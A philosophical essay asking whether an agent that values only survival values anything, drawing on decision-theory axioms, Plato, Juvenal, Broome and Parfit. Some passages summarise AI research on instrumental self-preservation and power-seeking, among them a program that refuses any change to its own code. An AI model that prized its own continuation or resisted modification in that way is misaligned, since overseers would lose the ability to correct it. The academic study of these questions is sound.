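# Can an Agent That Values Only Survival Be Said to Value Anything? Utility, Valuing and the Trading of Life against Other Goods

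## An agent that aims only at survival

A survival-only agent, real or imagined, ranks its options solely by how well they secure the continued existence of one thing: itself, the people in its charge, or a species. Warmth, love and meaning matter to it only when they lengthen survival. Decision theorists can determine whether such preferences are consistent, while moral philosophers ask whether an agent that has them values anything. Health services face a related practical problem whenever they compare longer lives with better ones.

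In an invented example, a planner runs a care home with 200 residents and cares only about whether they are alive next year. Visiting relatives bring in infections, so 94.0% of the residents survive the year with family visits and 94.5% survive without them. The planner therefore ends the visits, which saves one life a year on average (189 expected survivors instead of 188). The residents spend the year without their families, and the planner does not count this as a loss. A manager who also cared about the residents' loneliness might have made the same decision, but only after weighing that loneliness against the extra life, which the planner never does.

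(The planner could be a person, a committee with a rulebook or a piece of software. Nothing in the example turns on which, so "it" will do.)

The decision looks reasonable on its own, and a manager who cares a great deal about visits might also ban them to save a life. The two differ when the gain is smaller. If it fell from half a percentage point to a twentieth of one, so that the ban saved one life every ten years, the manager would probably let the families back in, but the planner would still keep them out. If the gain fell to zero, the planner would have no reason to prefer either policy, and might leave the ban in place simply because lifting it would take some work.

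### Whose survival

The planner wants other people to survive. An agent could instead want only its own survival, or only the survival of a species, and each would view the residents of the same home differently. An agent that wants only its own survival would see them as a source of income or infection. One that wants humanity to continue would care little about the difference between 94.0 and 94.5, because a single death among two hundred old people barely changes the odds of extinction. The planner values the residents' survival for its own sake and values nothing else, while the other two agents value it only for its effects.

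An argument that works against one of these agents can therefore fail against another. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand held an ethics close to the self-regarding version. *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (Moen, 2012) reports her view that friendship, prosperity and knowledge are valuable to an agent in proportion to how much they enhance that agent's own life. Rand asked her readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She argued that it could have no values because it would have nothing to lose. She may be right about the robot. But if the care-home planner were indestructible, its residents would go on dying at the same rate, and it would still have them to lose, so an argument from the agent's own vulnerability doesn't apply to it.

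Likewise, some objections to the planner don't apply to a person who chooses only for himself. A recluse who turns away all visitors in order to live longer gives up his own company with others. The planner makes that choice for the residents, and many relatives would first object that it had no business deciding this on the residents' behalf.

When an agent aims at the survival of its species, survival should be distinguished from how good the future is. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) contrasts two ways of improving the future: making it more likely that humanity survives, and making the future better if it does. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which presents the same series of essays, expresses this as the chance of "Surviving" multiplied by the value of the future given survival. As a hypothetical example, if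 the chance is 80% and the value is 10 on a scale that runs to 100, the product is 8. Making survival certain raises the product to 10, while leaving the chance at 80% and raising the value to 50 brings it to 40. An agent that aims only at the survival of its species would work only on the first factor, regardless of the product.

However, the first factor in that model, Surviving with a capital S, requires more than continued existence. Humanity fails to Survive if anything soon locks it into a future of almost no value, and extinction is only one way for that to happen. If people lived on for a million years in such a future, humanity would have failed to Survive by MacAskill's definition, but the survival-only agent would count all those years as a success. A case for putting Survival first in this sense therefore depends on valuing something besides continued existence, and it doesn't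 directly support an agent that cares only about continued existence.

### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it takes two items, whereas "good" takes one. If every preference is an evaluation, then the planner evaluates, and it is easy to conclude from this that it also values things, which is the point in dispute. A thinner sense of "preference" leaves that question open. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choice, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not follow him that far. To prefer, in this thin sense, is to rank one option above another in choice,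 and it implies nothing about feeling, belief or reasons. Valuing involves more than this, and although philosophers disagree about what it takes, they usually mean some mix of endorsement, emotion and seeing reasons.

A ≽ B means that an agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent between them when both hold. The planner strictly prefers the ban at 94.5% to the visits at 94.0%. If the visits also gave 94.5%, it would be indifferent.

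A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An agent has such a function only if its preferences obey certain axioms. For the planner, the simplest choice is 1 for each resident alive at the end of the year and 0 for each resident dead, which gives the visits an expected total of 188 and the ban 189. Other numbers can give the same ranking. With 50 for alive and 10 for dead, the visits come to 188 × 50 + 12 × 10 = 9,520 and the ban to 189 × 50 + 11 × 10 = 9,560. The size of the totals has no meaning in itself, because they only need to reproduce the planner's ranking.

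Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they explained a preference by the greater pleasure that the chosen thing would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure this quantity. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to construct numerical utilities from preferences instead. In this modern sense, the planner's 189 represents its preferences rather than an amount of satisfaction, so a planner that felt nothing could have the same utility function as one that was distressed by every death.

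### Ends, means and exchange rates

People want most things for the sake of other things. In Moen's example, people want prosperity partly for the food, drink and clothes it brings. They want those to avoid hunger, thirst and cold, which they want to avoid in order to stay healthy. Something has instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it brings about, and final value for a person who wants it for its own sake. Aristotle argued that a chain like this must stop somewhere, since desire would be empty if people chose everything for the sake of something further. His argument doesn't require every chain to stop at the same place, and many philosophers hold that pleasure, knowledge, friendship and virtue are all worth having for themselves. The planner's chains, however, all end at the residents' survival. It buys heating oil to keep the rooms warm, and it keeps the rooms warm so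 that fewer residents die of pneumonia.

An agent with more than one final end has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The exchange rate between two goods is the amount of one that makes up for losing a unit of the other. Suppose the troubled manager would allow visits if they caused one extra death a year, forbid them if they caused ten, and be indifferent if they caused four. She then values a year of visits for the whole home at four deaths, or two percentage points of survival.

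She may also fail to find any exact point. Perhaps between three deaths and six, neither policy seems better to her, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the visits, such as a summer party in the garden, should make one policy better than the other, and it doesn't. Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes this from incommensurability, which is only the lack of a common unit of measurement. Without such a unit, a person can still be sure that one thing is better than another, even if she can't say by how much.

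The planner has none of these difficulties. For it, no number of visits would make up for even a slight loss of survival. The same is true of an agent for whom survival "trumps" company, in the philosopher James Griffin's term, meaning that any amount of survival, no matter how small, is worth more than any amount of company. But if the ban and the visits both give 94.5% survival, that agent allows the visits, because it still values company. The planner is indifferent between the two, because company has zero weight for it. A good has zero weight for an agent if losing it, with survival held fixed, changes nothing in the agent's ranking.

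An agent can give a good zero weight and still promote it as a means to survival. If the visits had cheered the residents into eating better, and so raised survival to 95%, the planner would have kept the visits and might have paid the relatives' train fares.

### Three questions about the planner

People who dislike the planner's decision may say that it is irrational, that the planner doesn't really care about anyone, or that survival is the wrong aim. They often treat these objections as one, but each concerns a different question, and answering one doesn't settle the other two.

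On one reading, the charge of irrationality is about whether the planner's preferences are consistent or would lead it to work against itself. The question of whether it cares is about its attitude, and about whether ranking outcomes by survival amounts to valuing survival, the residents, or anything else. The last complaint is about whether survival is worth valuing for its own sake and, if so, whether it is worth valuing alone.

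Having consistent preferences, valuing something and aiming at something worth valuing are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can swap her A for C, C for B and B for A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer. Her preferences are inconsistent, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't value stamps. A miser can have perfectly consistent preferences and love his gold wholeheartedly, and one may still think gold a poor thing to love for itself. The planner aims at keeping residents alive, which nearly everyone thinks worth wanting, but that doesn't yet tell us whether the planner values their lives.

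### Socrates and Juvenal

The worry that a person can hold on to life by giving up what makes it worth having is ancient. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates raises it while in prison under sentence of death. His friend Crito has come before dawn with a plan of escape. The money is ready, and people in Thessaly will take Socrates in. Crito urges him to think of his children and of what people will say about friends who let him die.

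Socrates asks whether life would be worth having with a body ruined by disease, and Crito says no. Socrates then asks the same about life with the ruin of the part of a person that justice improves and injustice corrupts, which they agree is far more honourable than the body. He grants the objection that the many can kill us, but keeps to the earlier conclusion that "not life, but a good life, is to be chiefly valued" (48b, in Benjamin Jowett's translation).

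Taken alone, the line ranks a good life above mere life, which is consistent with mere life having some worth. Plato's Socrates then goes further, telling Crito that the only question left is whether escaping would be right, and that if it would be wrong, death "must not be allowed to enter into the calculation". He gives his own survival no weight once justice is at stake, whereas the planner gives weight only to survival.

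Relatives who quoted the passage against the planner would need to be careful, because Socrates goes on to equate a good life with a just and honourable one, which need not be warm or companionable. He even dismisses the education of his own children as a consideration that matters only to the multitude. He is also deciding only about his own life. He may be entitled to die for the sake of justice, but that would not entitle anyone else to let a resident die for the sake of visits.

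The Roman poet Juvenal made the point in *Satire 8*, in lines that writers have quoted ever since. After mocking noblemen who live on the fame of their ancestors, he describes how a man should earn respect for himself (lines 79 to 84). Suppose the tyrant Phalaris dictates false evidence for him to give, with the bronze bull in which Phalaris roasted his victims standing in view. Even then, Juvenal writes, he should think it the worst of wrongs to prefer existence to honour, and "for the sake of life to sacrifice life's only end" (Lewis Evans's 1889 translation). The Latin for "life's only end" is a plural, *vivendi causas*, the reasons for living.

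Juvenal, like Plato, is writing about honour, but he adds an idea that *Crito* lacks, which is that people live for reasons. On this view, whoever gives up those reasons to go on living has thrown away the end to keep the means. This is a serious charge against a witness who had such reasons and gave them up. Against an agent that never had any reason to survive beyond survival itself, it has force only if survival needs a reason. Juvenal seems to have had no doubt that it does. In his next lines he declares that a man who deserves to die is already dead, even while he dines on a hundred oysters.

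## Why the axioms of rational choice accept a survival-only agent

The care-home planner ranks its options only by the expected number of residents alive at the end of the year. We can check whether such a ranking is consistent because von Neumann and Morgenstern stated in 1944 the conditions that preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. These conditions apply to preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to their possible outcomes with known probabilities. The ban on visits is a lottery because it gives each resident a 94.5% chance of surviving the year and a 5.5% chance of dying.

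### The four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, which come to the following.

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A diner who can have soup or salad prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If the diner likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as bread, she likes soup at least as much as bread.
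- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam would swap a certain trip to Bangkok for some gamble between the other two.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p are. If the diner prefers soup to salad, she also prefers "soup on heads, bread on tails" to "salad on heads, bread on tails".

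According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the functions that represent the same preferences as u are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive. The planner could therefore use either 1 and 0 or 50 and 10 for a resident alive and a resident dead, because the second scale is 40 times the first, plus 10.

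Lotteries can also measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. Suppose the troubled manager would rather a resident have a year of life with visits than a year without them, and prefers either to the resident's death. This ranking doesn't show how close the middle outcome is to the top. But suppose she is also indifferent between a certain year of life without visits and a gamble with a 98% chance of a year with visits and a 2% chance of death. Then, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for a year with visits, a year without visits scores 0.98. The planner would refuse this gamble, and any other that added even the slightest risk of death, so for the planner both kinds of year score 1.

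### The proof for survival

Suppose first that there is only one resident. Let s(L) be the probability that she is alive on some fixed date under lottery L. The choice of date greatly affects what the agent does, but not the proof. A survival-only agent ranks A ≽ B if and only if s(A) ≥ s(B).

Completeness and transitivity follow because each lottery now has an ordinary number attached to it. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and the relation "at least as large as" is transitive.

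The other two axioms involve mixtures. If some chance device yields lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise, the resident's overall chance of survival is the weighted average p·s(A) + (1 − p)·s(C). For continuity, suppose that s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C). The agent is indifferent between B and the mixture when

p = (s(B) − s(C)) / (s(A) − s(C)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. (If s(A) and s(C) are equal, then so is s(B), and any p will do.) Suppose the home could install an air filter instead of banning visits, and that survival would be 98% if the filter worked and 93% if it failed. The ban gives 94.5%, so p is 1.5 divided by 5, or 0.3. The agent is indifferent between the ban and the filter when the filter has a 30% chance of working.

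The agent's preferences satisfy independence. If s(A) ≥ s(B), then p·s(A) ≥ p·s(B), and adding (1 − p)·s(C) to both sides preserves the inequality.

All four axioms hold, so by the theorem, a utility function exists. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome in which the resident is alive and 0 to every outcome in which she is dead. The expected utility of L is then 1 × s(L) + 0 × (1 − s(L)) = s(L), the number the agent was already using.

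A survival-only agent satisfies continuity, though this may seem the axiom it is most likely to violate, since it looks as if no reward could tempt it to risk death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt about continuity with an example: many people think that no chance of dying, however small, is worth running for $10, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Someone who wants the money but truly refuses every risk of death for it violates the axiom. The survival-only agent also refuses every such risk, unless the money would help keep it alive, but it doesn't want the money. It is indifferent between living with the $10 and living without it, so the axiom is satisfied when p, the probability of living with the $10 rather than dying, is 1.

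For the whole care home, an outcome is a list of who is alive and who is dead, and its utility can be the number of people alive, from 0 to 200. The expected number of survivors under a mixture is again a weighted average, so the same proof works with that number in place of s. The planner prefers the ban, with 189 expected survivors, to allowing visits, with 188, and this preference satisfies the axioms.

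But when many lives are at stake, caring only about survival no longer guarantees consistency. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described choices between money prizes in which many people violate independence. His example works equally well with lives. Suppose 100 residents fall ill, and the number who recover depends on the treatment and on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

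| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 100 | 96 | 96.36 |
| Treatment 2 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Treatment 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Treatment 4 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 32.64 |

A planner that shared the common attitude to Allais's prizes would choose treatment 2 over treatment 1, to be sure of not losing everyone. It would then choose treatment 3 over treatment 4, because everyone might die under either. But tickets 35 to 100 make no difference to either choice. Without those tickets, treatment 1 is identical to treatment 3, and treatment 2 to treatment 4, so independence requires anyone who picks 2 to pick 4. A planner that picked 2 and 3 would care only about survival, but no utility function over numbers of survivors would represent its choices. The care-home planner satisfies independence because it chooses strictly by expected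 survivors. It picks treatments 1 and 3, each of which gives 0.36 more expected survivors than the alternative.

### What zero weight is not

The planner gives visits zero weight, but a planner that gave them a tiny positive weight would be hard to tell apart from it. Suppose this second planner values a year of visits for one resident at 0.0001 of a life. A year of visits for the whole home is then worth about 0.02 of a life, so the second planner would also impose the ban to save one life a year, or one every ten years. It would allow visits only if the ban saved less than one life in fifty years. The difference is easier to see on a larger scale. The second planner would impose a ban covering 20,000 residents only if it saved at least about two lives a year, whereas the first would impose it for any saving at all, because it gives no weight to any number of visits.

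An agent that gives a good zero weight can also look like one that finds its options incomparable. The troubled manager, choosing between three deaths and six, found neither policy better, and adding a summer party to the visits did not change that. The planner behaves in much the same way when the ban and the visits both give 94.5% survival, because adding a party doesn't make it prefer the visits. The two differ when the choice is between the visits with a party and the visits without one. The manager prefers the party, but the planner is indifferent, as transitivity requires, because it ranks both options equal to the ban. A small improvement in survival also separates them. If the ban saved one more resident in a hundred years, the planner would choose it at once, while the manager might still be unable to say which policy was better, because her preferences, unlike the planner's, are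 incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts whether an agent need be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A planner that valued only survival could easily compare them, because it would give the reading no weight.

Confusing zero weight with a constant utility function is a more serious mistake. A constant function gives every outcome the same number, so every lottery has the same expected utility and the agent is indifferent between all of them. Such preferences satisfy the four axioms (total indifference is complete, transitive, continuous and independent), but it is hard to see what the agent could be after. The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 gave a version of the theory in which agents supply their own probabilities, ruled this case out with a separate axiom requiring that the agent not be indifferent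 between at least two options. Without that axiom, an agent's choices might reveal nothing about its beliefs, because a totally indifferent agent never prefers a bet on one event to a bet on another.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, excludes the constant function for a different reason. He asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would probably do, and he represents its goals by a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. His definition of "randomly generated" gives zero probability to what he calls uniform functions, which assign every outcome the same utility. He writes that a system with a uniform function has "in effect, no final goals" and doesn't seem to count as a genuine agent.

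This verdict doesn't apply to the planner, although its utility function is nearly flat. The planner assigns the same utility to a lonely year and a sociable one, or to a warm house and a cold one, as long as the same number of people live. But it assigns different utilities to a resident's life and her death, and one such difference is enough to give it a goal in Tarsney's sense, though perhaps a narrow one. Given a choice between survival figures of 94.5% and 94.0%, it will make an effort to get the higher one.

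Ayn Rand's immortal robot is a harder case. Suppose it aimed only at its own survival. It would survive in every possible outcome, so its utility function would be constant and it would have no more reason to do one thing than another. Rand's conclusion about the robot therefore follows from decision theory, but because death is not among the robot's possible outcomes, not because survival is the wrong sort of aim.

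### What the numbers measure

The planner therefore has a utility function and, in Tarsney's sense, a final goal. This does not settle whether it values survival, because the theorem derives utilities from preferences without referring to anything in the agent's mind. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI Safety* that preferences that satisfy the axioms behave "as if" they were maximising an expectation.

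Decision theorists disagree about how much to read into the "as if". Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two concerns: how people ought to act, and what their actions reveal about their mental states. A theory built to serve both was likely to acquire two readings, which Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls mentalistic and behaviouristic. On the mentalistic reading, which philosophers typically adopt, utilities are psychologically real. They measure something like the strength of the agent's desires, and those desires help to cause its choices. On the behaviouristic reading, which is typical of economists, utilities merely represent the agent's preferences, which are a matter of what it would choose.

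Suppose the planner is a clerk who looks up the predicted survival rate of every available policy each morning and, following a rulebook, adopts the policy with the highest rate. He has no view about the residents. On the behaviouristic reading, the office he runs has the utility function just described, and that description is complete. To say that the office banned the visits because the ban had a higher utility is only to say that it would choose the ban. On the mentalistic reading, the same statement explains the choice, but it may be false. It is true only if the clerk, the rulebook or the two together have a state that works as a desire for the residents' survival. The theorem can't show whether such a state exists, since it deals only with the office's preferences.

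A mentalist can reply that a preference is a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports is how philosophers and decision theorists usually understand the word. Completeness is then harder to satisfy than if preference were only choice, when it would hold automatically because the agent has to choose something. The planner must actually have compared each pair of options, or at least be disposed to. It can do this easily, because it can settle every comparison by looking at one number. But the argument then shows only that the agent judges some options more choiceworthy than others, and someone may judge one chess move more choiceworthy than another without caring who wins.

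Preferences don't settle the details of the mental state either. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses several variants of expected utility theory that determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent. Levine adds that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goals and its picture of the world, because many pairings of the two are consistent with the same behaviour. Someone who sees only that the planner has banned visits can't tell whether it wants the residents to live and believes that visitors carry infections, or wants quiet corridors and believes that visitors are noisy.

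Self-preserving behavior also doesn't show whether an agent values survival for its own sake or as a means to something else. Tarsney argues that survival is useful to agents with a very wide range of final goals. A destroyed agent can have no further effects, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival rarely takes an option away. A collector who needs to stay alive to complete her collection may therefore act for years like someone who wants only to stay alive. The two would choose differently if offered the last piece in exchange for their lives.

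Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for saying how they should behave. One reason it helps with advice is that, if utilities were independent quantities of desire, an adviser would have to explain why the planner should go by their average and ignore, say, the worst case. This needs no further explanation if utilities are constructed from preferences that satisfy the axioms, because they are then defined so that the planner prefers options with a higher average. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and recommends a behavioural reading of preference even to those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires in the everyday way. If either is right that the behavioural reading has a proper use, then having a utility function can't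 by itself amount to valuing, since in that use it implies nothing about the agent's mind.

Expected utility theory also cannot describe an agent's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this criticism and mentions an extension by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which an agent's preferences depend on the properties it perceives in each option. In this model, the planner's preferences would depend on one property, the number of survivors. We would learn more from this than from a list of utilities, but we still would not know whether the planner sees the survival of 189 people as good or merely as the larger number.

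### Describing the outcomes more finely

The proof would be worth little if no agent could fail the test. Critics of expected utility theory suspect that this is so, because an apparently inconsistent agent can always become consistent under a different description of its options. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences run in a circle, like those of the stamp collector. But Maurice explains that staying at home after turning down a mountain would make him look like a coward, while staying at home after turning down Rome would not. There are now two ways of staying at home, and he can rank everything in a line:

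home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering.

Maurice's explanation is plausible, but the same move works without a plausible explanation. The stamp collector could distinguish "stamp A when C was on offer" from "stamp A when B was on offer" and rank them however her swaps required. If every difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, and any agent can be called consistent.

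This objection weakens the bare claim that the planner has some utility function more than the claim that it has the one in the proof, which depends only on how many people are alive. Suppose that one Tuesday the planner allows visits at 94.0% survival, knowing that the ban would give 94.5%. A defender can still call it a utility maximiser by assigning a higher utility to a Tuesday with visits. But its utilities then depend on visits and the day of the week as well as on survival, so it is no longer a survival-only agent. The choice could fit the original function only if the planner had misread the odds. The claim that an agent values only survival therefore makes predictions that its choices could refute, unlike the claim that it maximises some utility function over freely redescribed outcomes.

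Broome's own answer limits the redescriptions. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) starts from the view, which he calls Humean after David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's little finger. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference are irrational, because people must want the means to their ends, other things being equal, and their preferences must be consistent. Broome argues that the moderate also needs a rule about which differences between outcomes count, because without one the consistency requirement is empty. The first of his two rules treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either rule makes some preferences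 irrational because of their content, which contradicts the Humean view.

The philosopher James Dreier tries to defend the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, they are irrational. If he cares about looking like a coward, that should show in his other preferences, including those between options nobody could actually offer him together, such as staying home after turning down Rome and going mountaineering. This seems right about Maurice, but the test can miss what someone else cares about. Another traveller might have the same circular preferences because going to Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home, and her answer about mountaineering would not reveal that. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* criticizes the whole effort to save the axioms by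 redescribing outcomes.

This dispute doesn't affect the planner. It needs only two outcomes for each resident, alive or dead, to have consistent preferences, and the difference between them is a good ground for a preference. Broome's rules therefore allow the planner's preferences. The rules forbid preferences that have no ground, but the planner lacks a preference where there is a ground for one. A year with one's family differs from a year without it in a way that would justify a preference, and the planner has none. To show that the planner is irrational, a critic would need a stronger rule that requires rational agents to prefer some things whether or not they care about them. Broome's argument leaves room for such a rule, because it gives up the Humean promise that would have excluded it, but it doesn't supply one.

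## What has to be specified before survival can be maximised

The care-home planner can compare policies because it has an exact objective, the number of residents alive at the end of the year. If the instruction had only been to "keep the residents alive", someone would still have had to decide who counts as alive and when to count them, and either decision can reverse the planner's choices.

### What has to persist

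Two planners that aim only at survival can disagree about whom to treat if they count different things as survival. Suppose a stroke leaves one resident permanently unconscious, but a feeding tube could keep her heart beating for years. A planner that counts beating hearts will pay for the tube before any treatment for her neighbours that gives less survival for the money, while a planner that counts conscious residents no longer includes her among the living.

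Derek Parfit discusses patients in this condition in *The Unimportance of Identity*. On his view, the resident's being alive just consists in the fact that her heart is beating and her other organs are working, so it matters that she is still alive only if those facts are good in themselves, for her or for anyone else. Mark Johnston reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that if being alive matters, then the heartbeat matters too, because her being alive consists in it. Parfit replies that this treats language as more important than reality. Anyone who knows that her heart is beating and that she will never wake learns nothing more about her from hearing that she is "alive". But his reply assumes that the heartbeat doesn't matter in itself. A planner that counts beating hearts rejects that assumption, so the reply gives it no reason to stop counting them.

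Parfit's larger claim is about what a person has reason to care about in wanting to survive. He imagines a Teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy. The copy is exactly like the traveller (qualitatively identical), but it is harder to say whether he is the same person (numerically identical). If the machine replaced only a few of the traveller's cells, he would surely survive. If it replaced all of them, many people think he would die. It is hard to believe that there is an exact number in between at which replacing a few more cells would kill him. Parfit concludes that in some of the middle cases the question "would he survive?" has no answer, and that we don't need one because we already know everything that will happen.

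Parfit thinks that most of what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, in which memories, intentions and character carry on from one time to another. (This continuity is unrelated to the axiom of the same name.) In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he holds that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". He also imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into the bodies of his two brothers, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. It is hard to see how he could be one of them rather than the other, or both at once, but he denies that the operation would be as bad as death. Parfit reports that the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to preserve the importance of identity, redescribed the case as one of two people who had shared their early stages and who both survive the operation.

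These disagreements affect what a survival-only agent does. Suppose that the rocket to Mars crashes 1% of the time and the Teletransporter never fails. An agent that wants its own body to last takes the rocket, because the Teletransporter always destroys its body. If the agent instead wants its memories and character to last, it uses the Teletransporter, which avoids the 1% risk of a crash.

For a computer program, the code offers a more exact test. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "survival agent" whose program is part of its environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent's utility is 1 at each step when its code equals its original code, and 0 otherwise. This is a strict test of qualitative identity. If the environment deletes the program and restores it a step later, the agent loses only one step of utility, but if the environment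 changes a single line, utility stays at 0 until the line changes back. The agent can still learn, because its record of past actions and observations is an input to the code and not part of it. However, it would refuse a permanent improvement to its code, even one that made the new program better at avoiding danger.

Other agents need not be so conservative. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. A stamp-collecting program that met both conditions could accept a faster version of itself that still collected stamps. The survival agent could not, because its goal is to preserve its existing code.

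Parfit's relations come in degrees, unlike equality between two pieces of code. A resident with dementia may keep half of her memories one year and a tenth three years later. The planner scores residents only as 1 for alive or 0 for dead, so if it adopted Parfit's view, it would have to choose a cut-off or give her a score in between.

### Over what horizon

An agent that knows what has to persist still needs a horizon, the stretch of future time over which it counts survival. A creature that doesn't age might have two options. Under option A, its risk of death is 1% every year. Option B is an operation with a 15% risk of immediate death, after which the risk is 0.5% a year.

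The chance of being alive after n years is 0.99ⁿ under A and 0.85 × 0.995ⁿ under B. With a constant yearly risk h, the expected lifetime is about 1/h years, which gives 100 years for A and 0.85 × 200 = 170 years for B.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive after 10 years | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| Chance of being alive after 50 years | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Expected years lived in the next 50 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
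| Expected lifetime in years | 100 | 170 |

An agent that wants to be alive in ten years refuses the operation (A), and one that wants the longest expected lifetime has it (B). If all that matters is being alive on a given date, B becomes the better choice between the 32nd and the 33rd year. An agent that counts the years it lives through within a given period prefers A for every period up to 69 years, because if it dies early it loses all the years in between. Two agents could therefore both aim to "survive the next fifty years" and disagree about the operation, with the one that cares only about being alive at the end choosing B and the one that counts years choosing A.

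A fixed date also distorts choices as it approaches. On 30 December, the planner has no reason to treat an infection that will kill nobody before January. Ring and Orseau's survival agent avoids this by using a moving window, which at each step gives equal weight to a fixed number of future steps and none to anything later. But a moving window can make an agent disagree with its later self. Suppose the window is ten years and another operation needs eight years to make up for its initial risk. If the agent decides today whether to have the operation in five years, it will refuse, because the window covers only five years after the operation. Five years later, the window will cover all eight years, so the agent will choose to have it.

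Another method is to count every year but give later years less weight. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) defines an agent with survival as its final aim as one that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ over all the times t at which it is alive, where γ is a discount factor. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, A is worth 49.3 and B 56.0, so the agent has the operation. At 5%, A is worth 15.8 and B 14.7, so it refuses. The two are equal at a rate of about 2.4%, but the aim of surviving does not determine which rate the agent should use.

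### Surviving for ever

An agent that wants only to survive for ever, rather than to some finite horizon, is indifferent between options A and B. Under any constant yearly risk of death h above zero, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore zero under both options, as it is for a creature with a 50% risk of death every year. The agent is also indifferent between any of these prospects and dying this afternoon. Its utility function is constant over all of them, like that of Rand's indestructible robot.

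Such an agent has something to aim at only if the risk of death can fall fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. If it falls more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, the chance is zero again. Suppose someone offers the agent a one-in-a-million chance of a refuge where the risk halves every year, and immediate death otherwise. The agent will give up option A for this gamble, because option A gives it no chance of living for ever.

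Expected lifetime at least distinguishes A from B, but it fails once any option includes a chance of living for ever, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite life makes the expectation infinite. An agent that maximises expected lifetime would then have no ground for preferring a 90% chance of the refuge to a one-in-a-million chance. It would also violate the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between endless life and immediate death to be exactly as good as a hundred years of life. Any such gamble has an infinite expectation if endless life has any chance at all, and an expectation of zero if it has none. The expectation can be infinite even if nobody lives for ever. If the chance of being alive after n years is 1/n, that chance falls towards zero, but the expected lifetime is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

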